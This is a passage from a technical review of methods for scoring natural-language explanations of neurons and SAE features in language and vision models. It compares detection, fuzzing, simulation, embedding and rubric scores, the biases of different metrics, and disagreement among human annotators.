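Fuzzing also depends on whether the judge notices wrong marks. When EleutherAI inspected individual features in 2024, their judge, Llama 3 70B, got most of the correctly marked passages right but failed on the wrongly marked ones. They suspected the task was too hard for it, which worried them because random wrong marks should be easy to spot. A judge that accepts every mark would be right on all 50 correctly marked passages and wrong on the other 20, for an accuracy of 71%. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share correct on each kind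 of passage and gives such a judge (50/50 + 0/20) / 2 = 0.50.

### Scores that need no verdict

Paulo and colleagues also tested two methods in which the scorer gives no answer of its own. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads the explanation followed by a passage, and the researchers record how probable the model finds the passage. They do the same with the placeholder explanation "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the explanation z for the passage x is

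log p(x | z) − log p(x | placeholder)

A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and each passage's value is the cosine similarity between its vector and the explanation's. A search engine might rank documents for a query in the same way. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost only about $50.

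Both methods turn these values into a score with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating passages have values 3 and 1 and two non-activating passages have values 2 and 0, the activating passage has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50 on average.

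Neither method samples an answer from a language model, so scoring the same explanation twice on the same passages should give the same result, apart from rounding errors. A new sample of passages can still change the result.

### Testing an explanation on the network

The remaining automated methods run the subject model again. For generation scoring, EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts to fit an explanation, then counted how many activated the feature. A significant fraction of explanations produced texts that didn't activate it. The cause could be a poor explanation or a language model that wrote poor examples, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Like the score used to train SAEExplainer, it also does little to penalise explanations that are too narrow.

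Atkinson and Feucht describe two variations on this idea. SASC, by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, subtracts the average activation on unrelated text from the average on text written to fit the explanation, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. MAIA is the agent that experiments on vision models, and its developers compared three sources of explanations for the same unit. GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each explanation, seven that should activate the unit and seven neutral ones. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 then picked from all 42 prompts the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. If the explanation is good, images made from the first seven activate the unit more than images made from the other seven. Because the prompts come from all three explanations, a narrow explanation can score lower if it leads GPT-4 to miss activating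 prompts written for another explanation.

Intervention scoring tests explanations of what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues motivate it with *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which they cite as showing that scores based on activations don't capture how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing a neuron. In their method, the subject model continues each of 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads a continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how probable it finds the explanation z as the ending. The score is the average over prompts of

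log p(z | amplified text) − log p(z | normal text)

If "numbers" has a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.005 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Unlike the other scores, this one can exceed 1. The subject model samples its continuations at random, so a second run with the same prompts would give a somewhat different score. As a check, Paulo and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the features and scored them again. The explanations scored higher when paired with their own features.

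### Rating by rubric

A judge can also read the explanation next to a passage with its active tokens marked and rate how well the two fit. Paulo and colleagues had human raters do this on a four-point scale, modelled on one that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2024 for features of Claude 3 Sonnet. A 1 means the explanation is unrelated to the text, a 2 means it is vaguely related, a 3 means it is present in the text but incomplete, and a 4 means it describes the activation of the tokens. A feature's score is its average rating over at least five passages. A language model can apply the same scale if the prompt contains these definitions.

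A detection judge isn't told which passages activate the feature, so its answers can be checked against the recorded activations. If it is too lenient, it accepts non-activating passages and loses points. A rubric judge sees which passages activate the feature before giving its opinion, and leniency raises the score of every explanation. If it sees only activating passages, it could reasonably give "the word 'stop'" a 4 on each, because none of them contradicts that explanation.

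Some rubrics combine several ratings. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, an LLM judge rates text produced with a feature amplified. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether the text expresses the intended concept (C), follows the instruction (I), and is fluent (F) (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). The score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the whole score 0. One borderline verdict can therefore change the score much more than it would change a plain average.

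### The SAEBench protocol

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, one of which is a version of detection. For each SAE, this test samples 1,000 features, excluding any that never activate, and records their activations on 2 million tokens of text in windows of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini writes each explanation from the windows with the highest activations and others sampled with probability proportional to their activation. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens.

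To score the explanation, GPT-4o mini then reads 14 shuffled windows without marks:

| Windows | How SAEBench picks them |
|---|---|
| 2 | Highest activations |
| 2 | At random, with probability proportional to activation |
| 10 | At random from the remaining text |

The judge predicts whether each of the 14 windows activates the feature, and the feature's score is the share of those predictions that are correct. The test takes about nine minutes per SAE on one graphics card.

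If none of the ten random windows activates the feature, a judge that answers "none" without reading anything gets 10 out of 14, or about 0.71, and one that answers "all" gets 4 out of 14, or 0.29. Under balanced accuracy, both would get 0.50. A score therefore has to exceed 0.71 to show that the explanation helped, and the only possible scores above that are 0.79, 0.86, 0.93 and 1. One changed verdict moves a single feature's score by a quarter of the distance from 0.71 to 1. SAEBench reduces the effect of single verdicts on the score for a whole SAE by averaging over 1,000 features.

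The 0.71 baseline also varies between features, because some are active often enough to turn up in random windows. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, about 72% of 128-token windows contain at least one active token. Seven of the ten random windows would then typically contain one. Answering "none" would score 3 out of 14, and answering "all" would score 11 out of 14, or 0.79. Two SAEs whose features differ in how often they activate therefore have different baselines under the same protocol.

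Karvonen and colleagues required every metric in SAEBench to be deterministic and reproducible. A test that relies on a commercial language model can't fully meet this requirement, because the model may answer differently next time and its provider may withdraw it. Karvonen and colleagues also note that LLM-judged scores have often failed to show significant differences between SAE designs. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team found in August 2024 that most designs performed about equally well, though better than the standard one.

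### Why scores from different papers can't be compared

The same judging performance gives different scores under different formulas and mixes of passages. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of activating passages and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. The table shows its expected scores on the mixes used by Paulo and colleagues, EleutherAI's detection test and SAEBench (assuming that no random window activates the feature), and on a mix closer to ordinary text. The correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers, both coded as 0 or 1.

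| Activating and other passages | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy of answering "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50 and 20 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 4 and 10 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 990 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

On the last mix, the judge has its highest accuracy and its lowest correlation. It wrongly accepts 99 passages and correctly accepts only 8, but these errors hardly affect accuracy because it correctly rejects so many non-activating passages. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the mix, but harder passages, such as ones about bus stops for the explanation "the word 'stop'", would lower it.

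AUC can't replace accuracy because it measures only how well the scorer ranks the passages. Suppose an embedding model gives every activating passage a similarity of 0.4 and every other passage 0.3. The AUC is 1, the maximum. But if a researcher counted only passages above 0.5 as a "yes", every passage would be a "no", and the accuracy on an even mix of activating and non-activating passages would be 0.50.

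The name a paper gives its formula can be wrong. Wang and colleagues, who used SAEBench to score 90 SAEs, call their measure "average precision", but the formula they print is plain accuracy. Average precision is a different measure, which summarises how well a ranked list puts the right items first. Formulas also differ in whether they penalise a wrong explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas and found that only five passed two basic checks. The five include correlation but not AUC.

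Scores from the same laboratory may not be comparable. In the notes to its code, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI warns that the scores for GPT-2 Small can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2 XL because the method changed slightly. It also reports a bug found in August 2023, three months after publication. The researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. For GPT-2 Small, this shifted the activations by a median of 0.009, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. The effect on the scores is probably small, but someone who repeated the work with the correct function would be explaining slightly different activations.

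### Typical scores

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reanalysed OpenAI's data and reports an average score of about 0.15 over all the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Scores fell in the later layers. Only about 0.3% of the neurons scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting.

Bills and colleagues got much higher scores by searching for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of using single neurons. They alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting its weights so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score at layer 10 rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Because the procedure adjusts the directions to fit the score, the result shows that high scores are attainable but is weaker evidence that the directions play a meaningful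 role in the model.

Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of SAE features with several methods. The table gives median scores for explanations from three sources. It also gives estimated costs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature. The embedding cost is for the small embedding model.

| Method | Random explanation | Llama 3.1 70B's explanation | Human explanation | Cost per 100,000 features |
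|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.75 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.71 | about $50 |

A score of 0.5 would be very good here for simulation, but it is what a random explanation gets for fuzzing. Explanations written by people and by Llama score practically the same on fuzzing and detection, but the human ones are clearly ahead on simulation. Fuzzing and detection may miss something that people do better, such as saying exactly which token is active and how strongly. The human explanations covered only 100 features, though, so a difference this size needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

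Scores also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of detection scores for Llama's explanations ran from 0.63 to 0.85. SAE features scored well above neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The neurons' median detection score was 0.59, compared with 0.74 for features of the largest SAE they tested on that model.

### How closely the methods agree

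Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations by five methods and computed the rank correlation between each pair:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The scores fall into two groups, and those within each group agree well. Fuzzing and simulation depend on which tokens are active, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend on which passages are active. Agreement across the groups is weaker, except between fuzzing and detection. Llama 3.1 70B did the fuzzing, detection and simulation, so part of the agreement among those three may come from the judge and not the explanations. An explanation with wording that Llama handles poorly would score badly on all three.

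Individual features show why some correlations are lower. One explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 by fuzzing but 0.19 by simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to notice whether the marked text was part of a web address, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the address were active. Another explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 by simulation but 0.43 by embedding. The simulator correctly picked out the word "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation", but the sentence as a whole has little in common with a description of conjunctions. An explanation about words for movement and progression scored 0.74 by embedding but 0.04 by simulation.

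A low correlation between two methods can mean that they measure different things or that one of them is noisy. In classical test theory, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If detection and simulation each had a reliability of 0.6, the observed 0.44 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.73. If both scores were perfectly reliable, the true correlation would be 0.44, and many features really would score differently under the two methods. Paulo and colleagues don't give the reliabilities, so we can't tell from the table which case is closer.

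The correlations also vary between sets of features. On a smaller set of 100 features, again with Llama as the simulator, the correlation between detection and simulation was 0.31 instead of 0.44. It was 0.38 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator. With only 100 features, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The 2024 paper differs more from the group's own earlier report. In July 2024, EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing, which fits the later results. But for explanations written from randomly sampled passages, it found no correlation between detection and fuzzing, while the later paper found 0.73. The earlier tests used an older judge, a different mix of passages and SAEs trained on GPT-2. The judge's failure to recognise wrong marks may explain much of the gap, because the fuzzing scores of a judge that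 accepts nearly everything depend little on the explanation.

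## Do the scoring formulas penalise a wrong explanation?

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow, and many scoring formulas penalise only one of these mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 formulas using NeuronEval, their notation that covers nearly every published method for scoring explanations.

### Activations and concept labels

NeuronEval defines a score as a function of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per input. The activation vector a holds the neuron's activation on each input. The concept vector c holds the probability that the explanation fits each input, which can come from people, a language model or a labelled dataset. In simulation, for example, c holds the simulator's predictions and the score is the correlation between a and c.

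In one familiar test, people rate only the inputs that activate a neuron most, so their answers measure only the explanation's recall.

If every entry is a yes or a no, and an input "matches" when the explanation fits it, three of the formulas are:

precision = (inputs that match and activate) / (inputs that match)

recall = (inputs that match and activate) / (inputs that activate)

IoU = (inputs that match and activate) / (inputs that match or activate)

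IoU (intersection over union) is the Jaccard index, which Network Dissection applies to image regions. Some papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the neuron. This swaps precision and recall, so readers have to check which convention a paper follows.

Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on pets and test it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

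| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score because both cover all three pets and the formula doesn't include the wild animals. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score, even though "cat" covers only one of the three activating images. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU score.

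### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues check other formulas for the same weaknesses by corrupting the labels of a neuron's correct explanation. The missing-labels test changes each "yes" in the concept vector to "no" with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds "yes" labels to random inputs until the number of "yes" labels has roughly doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases.

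The tests used simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, and eight sets of real neurons and similar units from vision and language models. A formula passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every test. The first two columns of numbers below give the scores, calculated from the definitions, for a perfect neuron that activates on one input in 1,000. The undamaged explanation would score 1 in every row. The last two columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

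| Formula | Score, half the labels | Score, twice the labels | Score fell, half the labels | Score fell, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |

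F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed. AUPRC summarises precision across all the thresholds for counting an input as a match. AUC failed the extra-labels test, where the score fell for only 59.2% of real neurons.

Most of the failures occur because few inputs activate the feature. Correct rejections then far outnumber wrong matches, so the wrong matches barely affect the score, as the previous section showed for accuracy. Every formula except recall passed the extra-labels test on concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are much rarer than that.

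The same weakness affects the detection scores in the previous section. The test of Paulo and colleagues measures accuracy on an even mix of activating and random passages, which estimates balanced accuracy. An explanation can match twice as much text as it should with almost no drop in its score. Embedding scores use AUC and have the same problem.

Scores based on newly written text have the opposite weakness. Researchers usually treat all the comparison texts as non-matching, even though some may match, so the concept vector is missing labels. They therefore need a formula that doesn't penalise missing labels, and such a formula can't penalise a narrow explanation either.

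Adding random labels only crudely imitates a broad explanation, because real mistakes usually involve related concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories, replacing a class with the next broader one in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The five recommended formulas passed again and balanced accuracy failed again, although its score dropped for 65% of neurons, compared with none in the earlier tests.

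Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, and there are exceptions to the average results. For the output neurons of one scene classifier, removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons but lowered correlation for 99%. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each formula ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Cosine similarity had passed both tests, but adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier cut its result from 0.90 to 0.04, although the neurons still responded to the same things. The other formulas were unaffected.

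The same kind of experiment across several models gave averages of 0.88 for correlation, 0.81 for F1 and IoU, and 0.67 for recall. This supports correlation as the best choice, but the experiment needs neurons whose function is already known. Most of those tested were output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that neurons inside the network may behave differently.

The tests also assume that the undamaged labels are correct. A formula that penalises wrong matches also penalises the judge's mistakes. In the previous section's example, a judge who wrongly accepted 10% of non-activating passages got a correlation of only 0.23 when 1% of passages activated the feature. Replacing balanced accuracy with correlation therefore removes a bias towards broad explanations but makes the score depend more on the judge. A formula that passes the tests can still give an unreliable score if the sample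 is small.

### How top-and-random samples hide a broad explanation

Correlation passes on a uniform sample of inputs, but researchers seldom use one because the sample may contain no activating text. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, it failed the extra-labels test, and the score fell for only 60.3% of real neurons. Drawing half the sample from the top inputs makes correlation behave more like recall.

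*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages with top activations and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. Only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the error. If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even if half the text it covers doesn't activate the neuron.

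Researchers can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a study of human raters, give each sampled input i the weight

wᵢ = p(i) / q(i)

Here p is the probability of drawing the input under uniform sampling and q is the probability under the sampling actually used. With n sampled inputs, the estimated correlation is

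ρ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where the same weights go into estimating the means μ and the standard deviations σ.

For example, a collection of 10,000 passages might contain ten that activate the "stop" feature, ten that mention bus stops, and 9,980 that don't contain "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" matches 20 passages, and its true correlation with the feature is 0.71. A researcher makes 2,000 draws with replacement, half from the ten activating passages and half from the whole collection. On average, 1,001 draws are activating passages, one is a bus stop passage and 998 are other passages. The unweighted correlation is 0.999. The weights are about 0.002 for an activating passage and 2 for any other, so the weighted totals are 2, 2 and 1,996. These are the same proportions as in the collection, so the weighted correlation is again 0.71.

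The correction requires every passage to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and it can't add passages that the sample missed. With 20 draws instead of 2,000, the sample would usually contain no bus stop, and the weighted correlation would also be 1. A small sample therefore needs to include passages chosen because they seem to match the explanation, for instance by searching for "stop", with weights that account for how they were chosen.

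### OpenAI's explanations under a stricter test

Huang and colleagues looked for such passages. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. These explanations were among the highest-scoring in OpenAI's data.

To find explanations that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To find explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and excluded ambiguous ones.

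The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real ones contained some information. However, about a third of the text they covered did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of the text that did. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia.

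F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, which suggests that a neuron's simulation rank within this top group is a poor guide to its F1. The result doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general, because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. The test also counts any activation above zero, however weak, while simulation gives more weight to strong ones. The gap between the two scores probably reflects both this difference and the top-and-random sampling.

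An explanation may also leave unclear which inputs it covers. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark counts. Over 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". For "mentions of pizza and related food items", one judge might accept all Italian food and another only pizza toppings. Both would be following the explanation, but they would give it different scores.

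Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way their explanations suggest. They ran the prompt "The year after 2000 is", which the model should complete with 2001, and recorded the activations of neurons whose explanations concern years or numbers. They then ran "The year after 2023 is" with those recorded activations in place of the normal ones. If the model uses these neurons to represent the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

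Their tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as random neurons, though those chosen for numbers had more. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect on every task, but it still took hundreds of them. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

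This is strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that they describe the neurons' inputs badly, because a neuron can respond reliably to years without much influence on the answer. Oikarinen and colleagues treat describing a neuron's inputs and describing its effect on the output as separate problems, and NeuronEval covers only the first.

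### Four measures in FADE

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework for evaluating explanations of both neurons and SAE features, use four measures instead:

| Measure | Procedure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Compare activations on text written to fit the explanation with those on random text | Size of 2 × AUC − 1 |
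| Responsiveness | Compare activations on existing passages that do and don't match | Size of 2 × AUC − 1 |
| Purity | Rank the same passages by activation and check whether the matching ones come first | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | Change the feature's activation and check whether more of the output fits the explanation | (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if negative |

For faithfulness, R₀ is the share of outputs that fit the explanation when the feature is switched off, and R is the highest share at any tested strength. If R₀ is 0.10 and R is 0.28, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.20.

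For responsiveness and purity, an LLM judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it matches the explanation, and the researchers discard the 1s. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which scores explanations written in a structured language, uses the same measures and also discards the 1s. Discarding them probably makes the scores more repeatable, because a judge is most likely to change its verdict on borderline passages. But the scores then don't penalise a vague explanation for leaving many passages unclear.

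Purity falls when an explanation leaves out part of what a feature responds to. If the "stop" feature is explained as "'stop' after 'don't'", passages with "can't stop" will rank near the top without matching it. Responsiveness is less sensitive to such omissions. Its AUC treats the activation as a predictor of the concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC computed this way fails the missing-labels test.

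Responsiveness and purity do not reliably detect an explanation that is too broad. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is explained as "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating passages do contain the word. Its clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts mostly writes about the kind people wear. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its explanation covers only "each", and its clarity and purity are both low.

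Puri and colleagues applied the measures to neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues, who had selected them by simulation score. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had much higher purity and responsiveness but slightly lower clarity. This comparison favours their method because they had used FADE to refine their prompts.

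Whether neurons or SAE features appear easier to explain can also depend on which measure a paper reports. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons had higher average clarity than SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69).

Faithfulness seems harder to reproduce than the other scores. Several of the paper's tables appear to report scores for the same set of SAE descriptions. Clarity (0.57), responsiveness (0.78) and purity (0.69) are the same in each, but faithfulness ranges from 0.16 to 0.21. This is probably because the model generates new text each time faithfulness is measured, while the ratings of existing passages can be reused.

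### Features that miss similar text

Sometimes the feature itself limits how good an explanation can be. A feature might activate on many harmful requests but not on others that look the same. The explanation "harmful requests" would then be too broad, but there may be no short description that separates the requests that activate the feature from the rest.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how common this is without using explanations. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This estimates the precision of an explanation that captures exactly what the original passages have in common.

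They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept 2,061 that activated often enough and still activated when the passages were shortened. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test, a score that allows at most one mistake in 14 passages. Yet 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and the detection score was only 0.24.

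Individual sensitivity scores are noisy because each is based on ten new passages. A feature that responds to 70% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82. Chance can hardly explain the 23, because such a feature would score 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time.

Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini could also lower the scores. Human annotators checked this by comparing new passages with a feature's original ones, without knowing where the new ones came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated. The low scores therefore seem to come mainly from the features, at least for features with high detection scores, the only ones the annotators saw.

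Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs grow from 65,000 features to a million. Their filters removed about half the features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest, so these averages cover the more common features and may not hold for the rest.

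## Why do human annotators disagree about features?

Researchers often use human judgments to check automated scores, but people can judge the same feature quite differently. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. Often, though, the study leaves a choice open, such as how general a label should be or what counts as "interpretable", and people choose differently.

### Labels at different levels of generality

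The human labels used to train MILAN, three for each neuron, show how much free-form descriptions vary. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to summarise, in one sentence, everything in the highlighted regions of a neuron's top images. They were told that the regions might show one thing or several, but not how general the summary should be.

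The published examples include these labels, with one neuron per row:

| One annotator | Another annotator | A third annotator |
|---|---|---|
| chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |
| whiskers of animals and flowers | items with many thin lines in a row | lines radiating out from a common nucleus |
| the legs of animals | legs of birds and animals | upper portion of animal legs |

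In the bottom row, the annotators clearly saw the same thing. In the top row, one person listed objects, another named the shape they share, and the third described one kind of object. All three may have looked at the images equally carefully.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across networks. Values this low suggest that they used the rescaled version of BERTScore, in which unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. According to the paper, agreement varied because some networks have neurons with clearer images.

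Two annotators can express the same idea in different words, so a low text similarity between their labels doesn't show that they disagreed about the neuron. A more direct test would be to apply the labels to new images. Suppose 100 new images include 10 brown snakes and 30 other long, thin objects, such as hoses. "Brown snakes" fits 10 images and "long, thin objects" fits 40, so the two labels match on 70. The agreement expected by chance is 58%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.29. These two labels lead to different predictions, whereas "the legs of animals" and "legs of birds and animals" would rarely do so.

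MILAN's descriptions matched the human labels better than the human labels matched each other. On the four image classifiers where both figures are available, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against human labels, while the annotators scored between 0.17 and 0.27 against one another. MILAN could score higher without describing the neurons more accurately, because a model trained on thousands of labels tends to use typical wording, which may be closer to most people's labels than any one person's label is. The two sets of scores may also not be directly comparable, since MILAN's description can be compared with three human labels at once.

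### Several meanings and few examples

When a neuron responds to several things, annotators also have to choose which to mention. Another of MILAN's neurons has the labels "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". All three annotators mentioned the shirts, but one left out the trees. If the neuron responds to both, that label is too narrow, and a score based on it would count the annotator's omission against the neuron.

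The annotators also spent only about 30 seconds on each neuron, or two seconds per image, although they had up to an hour. They earned 8 cents for each. A person working that fast is likely to settle on the first pattern that fits most of the images.

MILAN's three annotators saw the same 15 images, so differences in the sample can't explain their disagreement. But so few images can fit many descriptions. If every animal in the images is a brown snake, the annotators can't tell whether the neuron would also respond to a green snake.

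Raters can also disagree because they see different examples, especially if they see only a few. Suppose 20% of the passages that activate the "stop" feature contain "can't stop" and the rest contain "don't stop". A rater who sees five random passages has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing none with "can't stop". With 20 passages, the chance falls to about 1%.

### What counts as interpretable?

Some studies ask people whether a feature is interpretable instead of asking them to describe it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares standard SAEs with Gated SAEs, which separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strongly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability. Their raters, who didn't know which kind of SAE a feature came from, looked for an explanation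 of its behaviour, particularly on the examples with the highest activations. They wrote down any explanation they found and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

This leaves raters to decide how much the weaker activations matter. In the example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature's top passages were clearly about buffers, while passages from its whole range also included "Buffy". Two raters who agree on every fact about this feature could still answer differently, one "yes" because the top passages have a clear theme and the other "maybe" because the rest do not fit it.

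We can't tell from the study how often this happened, because no feature had two raters. For Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, five raters each judged one feature from each of the two kinds of SAE at 15 places in the network. That makes 30 features per rater and 150 ratings in total, the same as the number of features the paper reports. For Gemma-7B, which was covered at 12 places, six raters judged 24 features each and a seventh judged 48. That makes 192 ratings, again the same as the number of features.

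The design works better for comparing the two kinds of SAE, because each rater judged both kinds, so a strict rater lowered the scores of both. Gated SAE features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), with "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated SAE features are at least comparably interpretable. That is reasonable for the averages, but we can learn little from them about the label of any one feature.

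They also tested whether some raters gave higher labels than others. The evidence was weak for Pythia (p = 0.13) and somewhat stronger for Gemma (p = 0.03). Every Gemma rater judged the same mix of layers and SAE types, so the difference probably reflects how strict the raters were. However, the test compares only raters' overall labels. Two raters who each said "yes" to half their features would look identical, even if they would disagree about every feature they both rated.

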